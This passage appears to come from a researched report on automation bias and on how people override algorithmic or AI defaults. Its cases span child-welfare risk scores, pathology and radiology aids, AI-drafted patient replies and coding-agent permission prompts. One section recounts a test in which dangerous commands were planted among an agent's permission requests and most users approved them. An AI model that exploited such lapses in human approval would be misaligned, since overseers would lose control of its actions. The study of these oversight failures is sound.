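With c at 0.31, the 10.6-point gap would have shrunk to about 7.3 points, but it shrank to 1.8. Unless c was much higher by the later years, staff must have deferred to the default more often for white children than for Black children. White people were thus more likely to receive the default in both places, though it was the lenient decision in Kentucky and is the intrusive one in Allegheny County.

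The gaps also narrowed after the screening stage. Among families under investigation, the racial gap in how often the county opened a case fell by 5.6 percentage points, or about nine tenths. The gap in removals within three months fell by 3.1 points, or about three quarters. Rittenhouse and colleagues used abuse reports, which the county always investigates, as a comparison group. They don't claim that smaller gaps made children better off. The removal gap narrowed because removals became rarer among Black families under investigation, which could mean that help arrived earlier or that the tool had flagged families who didn't need an investigation.

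Fogliato and colleagues, by contrast, found no effect on the overall racial gap. The share of reports that staff screened in fell from 68% to 62% when a Black child was involved and from 59% to 53% otherwise, so the gap stayed at nine points. Their data end in 2017, when the fault was still distorting scores, while Rittenhouse and colleagues' data run to 2020. The two teams also studied different questions. A default can even out decisions among families with the same score and still leave a large overall gap, because Black families receive high scores more often. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that if the county had screened in only the highest-scoring reports, the shares would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points, so staff kept the overall gap smaller by departing from the tool.

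### A county that showed a colour but preselected nothing

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large, unnamed county in the western United States. The county's tool, in use since December 2021, also gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years. Each score comes with a colour from green to red and a label from "very low" to "very high". The software preselects no decision, and the county told staff to treat the score as one more piece of information. Vaithianathan led the team that developed Allegheny County's tool.

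Teams of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers meet for an hour to decide up to four reports. Because of a technical constraint, the score could appear only in morning sessions, and Haim and Vaithianathan used this difference to estimate the tool's effect. Using the tool made low-risk reports 9 to 14 percentage points less likely to be screened in, depending on the statistical controls, and had no clear effect on high-risk ones. The effects faded over time, even as teams consulted the tool more often.

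These estimates are shaky. The paper describes comparing mornings and afternoons before and after the launch, but also says that unreliable timestamps made such a design impossible. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%. This difference runs in the opposite direction to the tool's estimated effect, so the sessions differed in ways that had little to do with that effect.

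Haim and Vaithianathan also tried to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk estimate. The county never told staff what to do at each colour, but a team might well read red as "investigate". The colour changes at fixed points. For example, it goes from orange to red at an underlying model value of 0.73. The researchers therefore compared reports just above and just below each point, much as Albright did at Kentucky's cut-off.

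Screen-ins and formal investigations both jumped at the boundary between orange and red. Most of the other boundaries made no difference, though screen-ins unexpectedly fell at the lowest one, where "very low" becomes "low". With four boundaries and two outcomes, one or two jumps could be chance. The method also measures the effect of a colour that staff may have taken as advice, which is much weaker than an answer already selected.

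In Allegheny County, the tool had its clearest effect on high-risk reports, which came with a default, but it had hardly any effect on high-risk reports in the western county, where they had no default. The preselected answer and the approval rule could explain this contrast, but so could many other differences between the two counties.

Verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions also suggest that scores on their own have limited influence (Wildeman, 2026, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*). Caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or low ones, but seldom changed a decision to fit them. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on the past and left out context. They didn't object to algorithms on principle.

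### Why Spanish police kept 95% and Allegheny staff 61%

Spanish police officers who use VioGén, the domestic violence system described in the first section, kept its risk level in 95% of cases. Their job differs from that of Allegheny County's screeners in several ways that affect the match rate, so the 95% figure alone doesn't show that the police deferred to their software far more.

| | Allegheny County | Western county | VioGén |
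|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Yes, at high and low risk | None | A risk level for every case |
| Workload | 25–35 minutes for a call and its paperwork; over 80 decisions a day across the office | About 15 minutes per report, in a team | Reliance reportedly grew as workload rose |
| Information beyond the tool's | The call and the original records | The current report, which the model ignores | The woman's own account, though the software uses answers from the same interview |
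| Cost of departing | Supervisor's approval to screen out a high-risk report | None set by the software | Officers could raise the level but not lower it |

Allegheny County's screeners had more independent information than the Spanish officers, so they had more reasons to disagree with the algorithm. They could also reject a default in either direction, whereas VioGén's rule against lowering a level may have made officers' final ratings match the algorithm's more often.

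The percentages also cover different kinds of case. The 61% counts only reports that the tool flagged as high risk, and before the tool existed staff would have screened out about four in ten of those. The 95% counts every case, including the many low-risk ones. If the officers deferred to the software as often as Allegheny County's staff did, in 31% of the cases where they would have disagreed, they would still reach a 95% match rate if they had initially agreed with it in 93% of cases.

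## Do people correct the readings, drafts and actions that an AI has prepared?

Allegheny County's screeners could check a score against the phone call and the family's records. Professionals who review an AI's work can often check it in a similar way. A pathologist has the tissue on her screen, a doctor has the patient's message, and a programmer can read the command that a coding assistant is about to run. But they may have much more to check than one number, because a single wrong word or an omission can spoil a drafted letter.

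### Pathologists moved about halfway to the AI's number

Laboratories need to know what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests are unreliable when the share is too low. Counting takes too long, so pathologists estimate the percentage by eye, and they often disagree. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage for 20 images. They did this first without AI and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The predictions came from a working program whose counts were highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

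On average, participants gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.51, so they moved about halfway to it. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of the weight on advice that ignores the direction of the move:

weight = |p − b| / (|r − p| + |p − b|)

As before, b is the unaided estimate, r the AI's and p the final answer. Suppose a pathologist's unaided estimate is 30%, the AI's is 50%, and her final answer two weeks later is 20%. She has moved away from the AI's estimate, so the formula in the first section gives −0.5, but this one gives a positive value, 10/40, or 0.25. Some of the 0.51 may therefore reflect ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same image.

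A regression that does account for direction gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.44 and the participant's own estimate 0.55. It also has a weakness, because no group repeated the task without the AI. If a pathologist's first estimate was careless, a better second look would bring her closer to the truth, and so closer to an accurate AI prediction, even if the AI had not influenced her. This is less of a concern when the AI's prediction was further from the truth than the participant's own estimate. The AI's influence was weaker in those cases but still statistically significant, so participants partly discounted bad predictions rather than ignoring them.

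Time pressure raised the average weight participants gave the AI from 0.48 to 0.54. White, Jiang and Albarracín found a similar effect for defaults in general. Being rushed also made participants' own judgement worse, which is a good reason to give it less weight. Working alone, they missed the true percentage by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they missed by 11.7 and 12.2.

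The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, but it also caused new errors around a threshold that matters in practice. One kind of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist would have said 20% but moves halfway to the AI's prediction of 40%, she says 30% and passes a sample she would have rejected. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the participant moved across the 25% threshold to the same side as the AI's prediction. The move was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38.

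Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 wrong moves as an automation bias rate of 7%. That is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was on the right side of the line and those where the participant had started on the wrong side, so it isn't an undercorrection rate. The rate must be higher among the estimates where the AI could have led someone astray. Time pressure didn't change the number of wrong moves, which was 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. The final answers in these cases were further from the truth under the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), but with so few cases the difference could be chance.

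### Experience helped, but not always enough

Participants gave the AI about 0.06 less weight for each step up in experience, for example from under 5 years to between 5 and 10. An earlier and better-known experiment on mammograms found a much larger difference between experience levels. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose results *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

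| Radiologists' experience | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare ratings made with wrong suggestions to ratings made with right ones, not to ratings made without a suggestion, so the drop combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Even so, very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The effect is probably smaller in a clinic than in this experiment, because few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. But a product that is wrong less often gives its users less reason to stay alert.

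A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, with and without an AI that sometimes marked a harmless feature as a bulge. Inexperienced readers called such scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers it stayed at 19, which suggests that a specialist can sometimes disregard a false alarm, though each group had only a few people.

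A doctor can also read an image correctly and still follow the AI's wrong estimate when planning the patient's care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, scored their ratings of breast images separately from their plans for the patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, trainees who had rated the image correctly still changed the plan to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. A wrong rating with the right plan occurred in 4.3%. Recording only the ratings would have missed most of this influence.

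### Doctors who sent faulty drafts

Patients in many countries now write to their doctors through an online portal, and some health systems use a language model to draft the replies. Each draft is a pre-filled answer several sentences long, and the doctor can edit any of it or send it unchanged as her own message.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained a serious error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled the name of a drug and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's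 diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the 20 doctors missed, on average, two thirds of the four errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Most missed even the misspelled drug name, whereas Beck and colleagues' annotators caught most planted spelling errors.

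Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least four doctors in every case must have edited the draft but left the error in. The match rate would count these doctors as having overridden the AI, even if they only softened the greeting or cut a paragraph without reconsidering the diagnosis. It is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone has caught a mistake in drafted text.

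The experiment had no group that wrote replies without a draft, so it can't show how many of these errors the drafts caused. A doctor who writes her own reply is unlikely to misspell the drug in the same way, but she might also mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. The doctors also knew that no real patient would read their replies. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought its drafts were safe to use, although nearly all of them had just sent at least one unsafe draft. Biro and colleagues suggest that the good drafts made the doctors less watchful. Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no error, and a doctor who has approved several sound replies in a row has less reason to read the next one closely.

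### When starting from scratch was just as easy

In real clinics, by contrast, staff seem to leave most AI drafts unused. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) followed 75 health workers at a large New York health system for ten months. Generative AI drafted a reply to every message. Staff could start with the draft, start from scratch or use their usual reply window, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. They chose the draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one. Better instructions to the model raised use of the drafts from 12% to 20%. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support staff favoured warmer ones.

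*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports similar findings from other hospitals, where use of drafts in live trials was low and the drafts nearly always needed editing.

The New York staff had little to gain from the drafts. The median reply took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without one, a difference of 24 seconds. At a use rate of 19.4%, a worker discards about four drafts for each one she uses, so she loses all the time she saved if she spends more than about six seconds on each discarded draft. The system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that staff never answered. The drafts may not have caused the 24-second difference, since people probably chose a draft more often when the message was easy.

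An analysis from Dartmouth College helps explain why people would rather write their own replies. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written without seeing them. They counted how much of each draft the clinician would have to delete, and how much she would have to add, to arrive at her own reply. If P is the share of the draft that she could keep, and R the share of her own reply that the draft already contains, then

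score = 2PR / (P + R)

If a draft has ten sentences and the clinician's own reply would have four, two of which are in the draft, precision is 0.2 and recall is 0.5, so the F1 score is 0.29. The clinician would have to delete eight sentences and write two.

The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as saving about a quarter of the editing. That assumes deleting a sentence takes as much work as writing one, which probably underrates long drafts. Timothy Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, guesses in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that drafts won't help much until doctors have to edit less than 30% of the text. By that standard, most of the New York staff were sensible to start from scratch.

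Better models may not close the gap. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored 0.24, slightly below the best AI. Doctors differ in what they would tell the same patient, so a model would have to adapt to each doctor for its drafts to suit them all. Much of what a doctor would have to change is therefore a matter of judgement or taste rather than a mistake.

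Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. These questions can matter a great deal. In one case, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. Someone reviewing that draft would find nothing false in it, and would notice the missing question only by thinking about the patient herself, which is the work the draft was supposed to save.

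### Why low use and poor correction can both be true

The doctors in Biro's experiment left most of the errors in the drafts, while the New York staff rejected four drafts out of five. These results are compatible because they measure decisions at different stages. The New York staff were choosing whether to use a draft when they could just as easily start from a blank page, whereas Biro's doctors were already working from one. A person can reject most drafts and still fail to correct errors in the few she accepts.

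The Dartmouth analysis scores how far a draft is from the reply a doctor would have written without one, which is the blank-form comparison that Biro's experiment lacks. But nobody in the analysis edited a draft, so it doesn't measure actual corrections either. A doctor who sees a draft may settle for a reply she would never have written, because of anchoring or because rewriting takes effort. If the average draft would need a lot of rewriting to match her own reply, and she changes only a few words, the difference between the rewriting needed and the changes she makes is the draft's influence.

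The number of bad replies that reach patients depends on how often doctors use the drafts and how well they correct them. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* describes a 2024 study in which 7% of AI-drafted replies would have been unsafe to send unedited. Suppose a system drafts 1,000 replies, of which 70 are unsafe, and doctors miss two thirds of the unsafe drafts they work from. If they start from every draft, about 47 unsafe replies go out. If they start from a random 19.4% of the drafts, about 9 do. The rates come from different hospitals and tools, and this calculation leaves out the mistakes doctors make unaided, but it shows how low use can limit the damage from poor correction.

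Clinicians tend to discard the AI drafts that have more errors. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, studied 1,570 messages at Stanford, where clinicians had used only 132 of the drafts. An AI checker found 0.27 errors per draft among those they used and 0.69 among those they discarded. Many of the discarded drafts had obvious faults, such as another patient's data or the wrong name in the greeting.

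Subtle errors, such as failing to send a patient for urgent care, made up a slightly larger share of the problems in the drafts that clinicians used. This would be expected if people screen out the faults they can see and trust what remains. But the evidence is weak. The checker found only 36 errors in the used drafts, so differences of about one percentage point amount to one or two errors. The checker was also unreliable, assigning exactly the same errors as a physician in only half of a sample of 100 messages. It examined the drafts, not the replies that patients received, so clinicians may have removed some of the 36 errors when editing.

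An office that removed the option to start from scratch, to get more use out of its drafts, would also remove this first screening. Doctors would then have to correct the drafts they now throw away, and Biro's results give little reason to think they would do it well.

### AI agents that ask permission

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files or running commands on the user's computer. Many agents ask the user to approve an action before they take it. She wants the task done, and approving takes a moment, while refusing leaves her to work out what the agent should do instead. The proposed action is therefore a default in the same sense as the AI's figures in Beck and colleagues' experiment, even though strictly speaking the default is refusal, because nothing happens if she doesn't answer.

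Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before every file change and every command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, which the company takes as a sign that many users approve them by reflex.

The 97% approval rate can't show that on its own, and neither could VioGén's 95%. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who reads every request and refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9%, and a user who approves everything without reading approves 100%. These rates are almost the same, although only the first user catches the dangerous requests. Real users probably refuse most of the 3% because they find the command unhelpful or have changed their minds.

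Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, so they evidently don't agree to everything. But a plan involves many more choices that a programmer may dislike than a command does, and rejecting a plan can be a way to ask for changes. The gap between 39% for plans and 3% for commands is therefore weak evidence that people read plans carefully and commands carelessly.

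A better test is to plant a request that the user ought to refuse. Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, so the undercorrection rate was about 86%, higher than that of Biro's doctors. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

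Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, and interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that tiredness and lack of time affect how closely people watch an agent. But the testers who clicked through requests fastest may also have been the most likely to reach a fiftieth, so part of the drop may be due to a different mix of testers late in sessions.

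The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less to fear from a bad command than a programmer at work does. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to support replacing manual approval with the automatic check. Still, the effect was so large that ordinary approval seems unlikely to catch most dangerous commands.

Anthropic doesn't say how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the experiment gives no overcorrection rate. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses a design that can measure both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. Each participant deals with 18 actions by an AI assistant, of which 11 are necessary for the task and 7 go beyond it. This known mix makes approval rates easier to interpret, since someone who makes no mistakes would approve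 61% of the actions and someone who approves everything would approve 100%.

Many users have stopped answering requests at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the permission checks, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the program not to ask again about commands. About 43% have set up standing rules that in practice let through almost anything. The 97% figure excludes these users, or includes them only for requests that their rules don't cover. Since August 2026, new sessions on most of the company's individual and team plans have used the automatic check by default, so an action that passes it goes ahead unless the user steps in.

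Switching to automatic approval shows that users don't find the requests worth their time, but they may still be supervising the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, which covers an earlier study by Anthropic, reports that experienced users approve actions automatically more often and also interrupt the agent more often. A programmer who approves every action automatically but watches the screen and stops the agent when it goes wrong has the same settings as one who isn't watching.

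## What happens when an override requires a reason?

A user can refuse a coding agent's command with one click, without giving a reason. In some offices, officials must explain in writing why they rejected the software's answer but not why they accepted it, which makes rejecting it more work. The requirement may also make them reconsider, and it leaves a record that somebody can later hold against them.

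The added work, the second look and the written record should affect good and bad overrides differently. Typing a reason takes as long when the person is right as when she is wrong, so the added work should discourage both good and bad overrides. Thinking again should reduce both mistaken overrides and mistaken acceptances, provided she knows enough to benefit from a second look. The effect of the record depends on what she expects its readers to want.

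| What the requirement does | Undercorrection | Overcorrection |
|---|---|---|
| Adds work to overriding | Rises | Falls |
| Makes her think again | Falls | Falls |
| Leaves a record for someone who wants accuracy | Falls | Falls |
| Leaves a record for someone who wants compliance | Rises | Falls |

The added work of writing a reason mostly affects overrides that a decision-maker is unsure about. Like the tedious form in the earlier example of a judge, it raises the confidence she needs to override. If she minds writing a reason a fifth as much as making a wrong decision, she overrides only when she thinks the default is more than 60% likely to be wrong, instead of more than 50%.

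Whether losing the overrides in between helps depends on how accurately she estimates the chance that the default is wrong. Suppose she puts that chance at 55% in each of 100 cases. If the default is wrong in 55 of them, keeping it leads to 55 mistakes and overriding it leads to 45, so requiring a reason does harm. If she is overconfident and the default is wrong in only 40, keeping it leads to 40 mistakes and overriding it leads to 60, so the requirement helps.

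### Extra work for rejecting an AI's figure

Beck and colleagues tested the effect of added work in an experiment with company emissions. The 2,784 online workers, all in the United States, each checked ten tables. About half, chosen at random, had to supply the right number after rejecting the AI's number. The researchers had chosen the figures presented as the AI's. The results cover only the last seven tables, because the first three served a separate test. In those seven, four of the AI's figures were wrong and three were right.

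Workers who had to supply a value made fewer corrections. They left more wrong figures in place and changed fewer right ones, as expected from the table above when a correction takes more work. Yet Beck and colleagues found that these workers handled 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% for the others (p = 0.028).

It may seem odd that people who missed more errors were more accurate. With four wrong figures and three right ones,

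accuracy = 1 − (4 × undercorrection + 3 × overcorrection) / 7

For example, if undercorrection rose by 3 percentage points, overcorrection would have to fall by nearly 9 for accuracy to rise by 2. So the requirement must have prevented more false alarms than it caused missed errors.

Requiring workers to type a correction may have affected their answers partly by making them check the AI's figure. In the table for the company BlackBerry, the AI's figure was right, but only 21% of workers handled it correctly, because recognising this required knowing two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. A worker who doubts a correct figure and has to type a better one may look through the table, find nothing better and change her mind, whereas a worker who only has to click "incorrect" can do so without searching.

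In a regression that controlled for workers' characteristics and the time they took, the requirement was still associated with fewer corrections and less overcorrection, but accuracy was unchanged. Controlling for time is questionable because finding and typing a number takes time, so the control may remove part of the requirement's effect. The raw comparison avoids this problem because it relies only on random assignment. Either way, the difference is small, at most about one decision in 50.

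The experiment doesn't show what happens when people must give reasons, because workers supplied a number without saying why the AI was wrong and had no supervisor to answer to. Beck and colleagues suggest that, if the drop in corrections is unwelcome, one group should judge the AI's answers and another should correct the ones it rejects, which would give the judges the same amount of work whatever they decided. An office can't split a requirement to give reasons this way, because only the person who made the decision can explain it.

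### Bonuses, early errors and attitudes to AI

Beck and colleagues paid every worker £1.95 and also offered half of them a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference to any measure. It was worth only 7.5 pence to a worker with an average chance of winning, so this is weak evidence about incentives in general. The workers may also have been trying hard already and still found some of the tables too difficult.

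The AI's first three figures were randomly either all right or all wrong, which had no clear effect on how workers treated the next seven. This result counts somewhat against Biro and colleagues' suggestion that good drafts made their doctors less watchful, although three figures may be too few to build or destroy trust.

Workers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers looked at. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation in a seemingly unrelated survey. Those with less favourable views changed more of the AI's correct figures but also caught more of its wrong ones, and were more accurate overall. This held after controlling for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. But researchers can't assign attitudes at random, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, such as how carefully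 they read.

Scepticism was also unusually useful in this experiment because more than half of the AI's figures were wrong. Suppose a sceptic's undercorrection rate is 5 percentage points lower than an enthusiast's and her overcorrection rate is 5 points higher. She would be 0.7 points more accurate than the enthusiast when four of seven figures are wrong, as they were here, but 4 points less accurate when only 10% are wrong.

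### Reasons for prescribing an antibiotic

Clinicians often prescribe antibiotics for colds and similar infections that antibiotics don't help. Meeker and colleagues tried to reduce this by asking clinicians for written reasons, which they called "accountable justification". They tested it in real clinical work, first in a pilot and then in a larger trial published in JAMA in 2016. The software applied a rule based on the diagnosis and made no predictions.

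*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes the pilot's procedure. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of the listed infections, an alert showed a summary of the guideline and a box for her reason for prescribing. It also showed a notice that her answer would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If she left the box empty, the record would include the sentence "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If she cancelled the order, she didn't have to write anything and nothing appeared in the record. The default was therefore to follow the guideline, which a clinician overrode by prescribing.

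*The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review of such programmes, reports that the requirement reduced inappropriate prescribing in the larger trial by 7.0 percentage points relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). It reports no significant effect in the pilot, which was too small to rule one out. The pilot's odds ratio was 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 2.29, which is consistent with either a large fall or a large rise.

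If the larger trial's alert worked like the pilot's, a clinician in a hurry could leave the box empty, so the added work probably explains little of the 7 points. Concern about the record is a more plausible explanation, because an empty box left an awkward sentence there for colleagues to read. Asking for a reason also signals that prescribing is not recommended, according to the trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, and this may change what the clinician believes is best for the patient. Clinicians had already taken a course on the guidelines, so the alert probably worked more as a reminder than as new information.

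We learn less from the trial about good overrides, because the 7 points refer only to inappropriate prescriptions and don't show whether clinicians also withheld antibiotics that patients needed. In the pilot, the designers reduced that risk by switching off the alert for patients with conditions such as heart failure, to whom the guidelines didn't apply. Designers of a predictive tool can seldom do the same, because they can seldom list the cases in which staff should override the model. If they could, they could build those exceptions into the tool, and staff would have less need to override it.

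### Does accountability reduce automation bias?

In the 1990s, psychologists began using simulated flight tasks to test whether accountability makes people check automated advice. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, shows how often students followed wrong advice when they weren't held accountable. The students monitored gauges and a map while an automated aid told them what to do. They knew that the instruments were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't. In six events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and on average students followed it in 3.92 of them. About 23% followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

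The students guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, but the actual figure was 94%. Exaggerated trust in the aid therefore doesn't explain why they followed it when more reliable instruments showed that it was wrong.

*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported that people who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to automation bias in a simulated cockpit. In a 2000 follow-up, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found fewer automation bias errors among students whom they had made accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Wilkins cites the 2000 experiment in a thesis on accountability and automation as evidence that accountability improves performance.

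A smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students pick out targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable.

Results from professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots in airline-type cockpits and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Professional pilots are used to answering for their decisions, so an experimenter's demand that they do so may add little. The same could be true of judges or experienced caseworkers.

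In most of these experiments, people had to answer for how well they performed, whereas an official who must explain only her overrides has to answer for disagreeing. You On AI Field Guide's *The Accountability Paradox* summarises research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that having to justify a decision improved people's judgement when they didn't know what their audience thought. When they did know, they tended to say what the audience wanted to hear. Requiring reasons only when the official rejects a recommendation gives her a strong hint that her employer prefers her to accept it.

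Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, explain why accountability could make managers rely on an algorithm more or less. A manager may think the people she answers to value an algorithm's objectivity, which makes its advice easy to defend. But accountability also makes people examine advice more critically, and people tend to judge an algorithm more harshly than a person for the same mistake.

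### Reasons for both choices

A requirement can also apply to every decision, including decisions to follow the machine. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this with students on a data science course at an American university. Each student wrote a short research proposal and then saw eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 all at once. The researchers had instructed the model to make four of them sound and four flawed. One flawed suggestion cited a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data.

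The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion without comment. Another 64 had to write a brief reason each time, whichever they chose.

| | No reasons | Reasons for both choices |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted (undercorrection) | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions rejected (overcorrection) | 19% | 14% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

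Students who gave reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions. They also rejected slightly fewer sound ones, though that difference could be chance. Half the suggestions were flawed, so the share of correct decisions rose from 58% to about 72%. The workers studied by Beck and colleagues had extra work only when they rejected an answer, and they let more errors through. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results fit the predictions about the effects of thought and of added work.

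The other two effects are poor explanations for the students' improvement. Accepting and rejecting both required a reason, so the extra work didn't favour either. The exercise was anonymous and ungraded, so students had little to fear from what they wrote. Extra clicks didn't seem to help either. In a third group, which could accept all the suggestions at once, 32% accepted them all, almost the same share as among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately but gave no reasons.

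Students may still have done better because they spent longer on the task. Among those who didn't accept everything, the median time was about five minutes when they were asked for reasons and two when they weren't. Tao and colleagues also point out that being asked for a reason may suggest that something is wrong. But if that had made students generally suspicious, they should also have rejected more of the sound suggestions.

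Many of the reasons were poor. Students accepted flawed suggestions with remarks such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable", and some rejected every flawed suggestion as "Not really necessary". Of the students who rejected the suggestion with the false theory, only 14 questioned whether the theory was true. Another 18 rejected it solely because it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. A supervisor reading these explanations would have had trouble telling which students had found the mistake.

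Some of the 14 recognised the mistake because they already knew something about theories of learning. Tao and colleagues therefore suspect that asking for reasons mostly helps people who are well prepared. The requirement lets people use what they know, but it can't supply missing knowledge. The size of the improvement also depends on the unusually high share of flawed suggestions. In an office where 95% of recommendations are sound, staff would have fewer errors to catch and would probably tire of explaining why they agreed.

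### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The UK Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, asks officials for a reason when they reject its algorithm's recommendation, but not when they accept it. The tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), applies "business rules" to migrants' records and recommends people for decisions or enforcement action. According to PPC Land's *UK Home Office faces complaint over secretive immigration algorithms*, it began as a pilot in 2016. It now covers preparations for returning people to other countries, failed applications to the EU Settlement Scheme, digital reporting conditions and referrals to other departments for sanctions.

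The Home Office's *IPIC Reporting and Offender Management (ROM) User Guide* (2023) tells staff to look for cases under four tabs: recommended, accepted, rejected and on hold. A recommendation therefore seems to stay pending until an official deals with it, so it would not be a default in the strict sense. But accepting it takes less work than rejecting it, as with the AI's figures in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

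The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials and other information about the tool after a year of freedom of information requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group asks what would stop officials with targets and a backlog from "rubberstamping" recommendations.

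Officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, and this is harder to interpret than the requirement to give reasons only for rejections. It could put pressure on officials, because there is more time to persuade those who reject a recommendation, while those who accept one soon lose the chance to reconsider. It could also have a practical purpose, if accepting a recommendation sets off steps that are hard to reverse.

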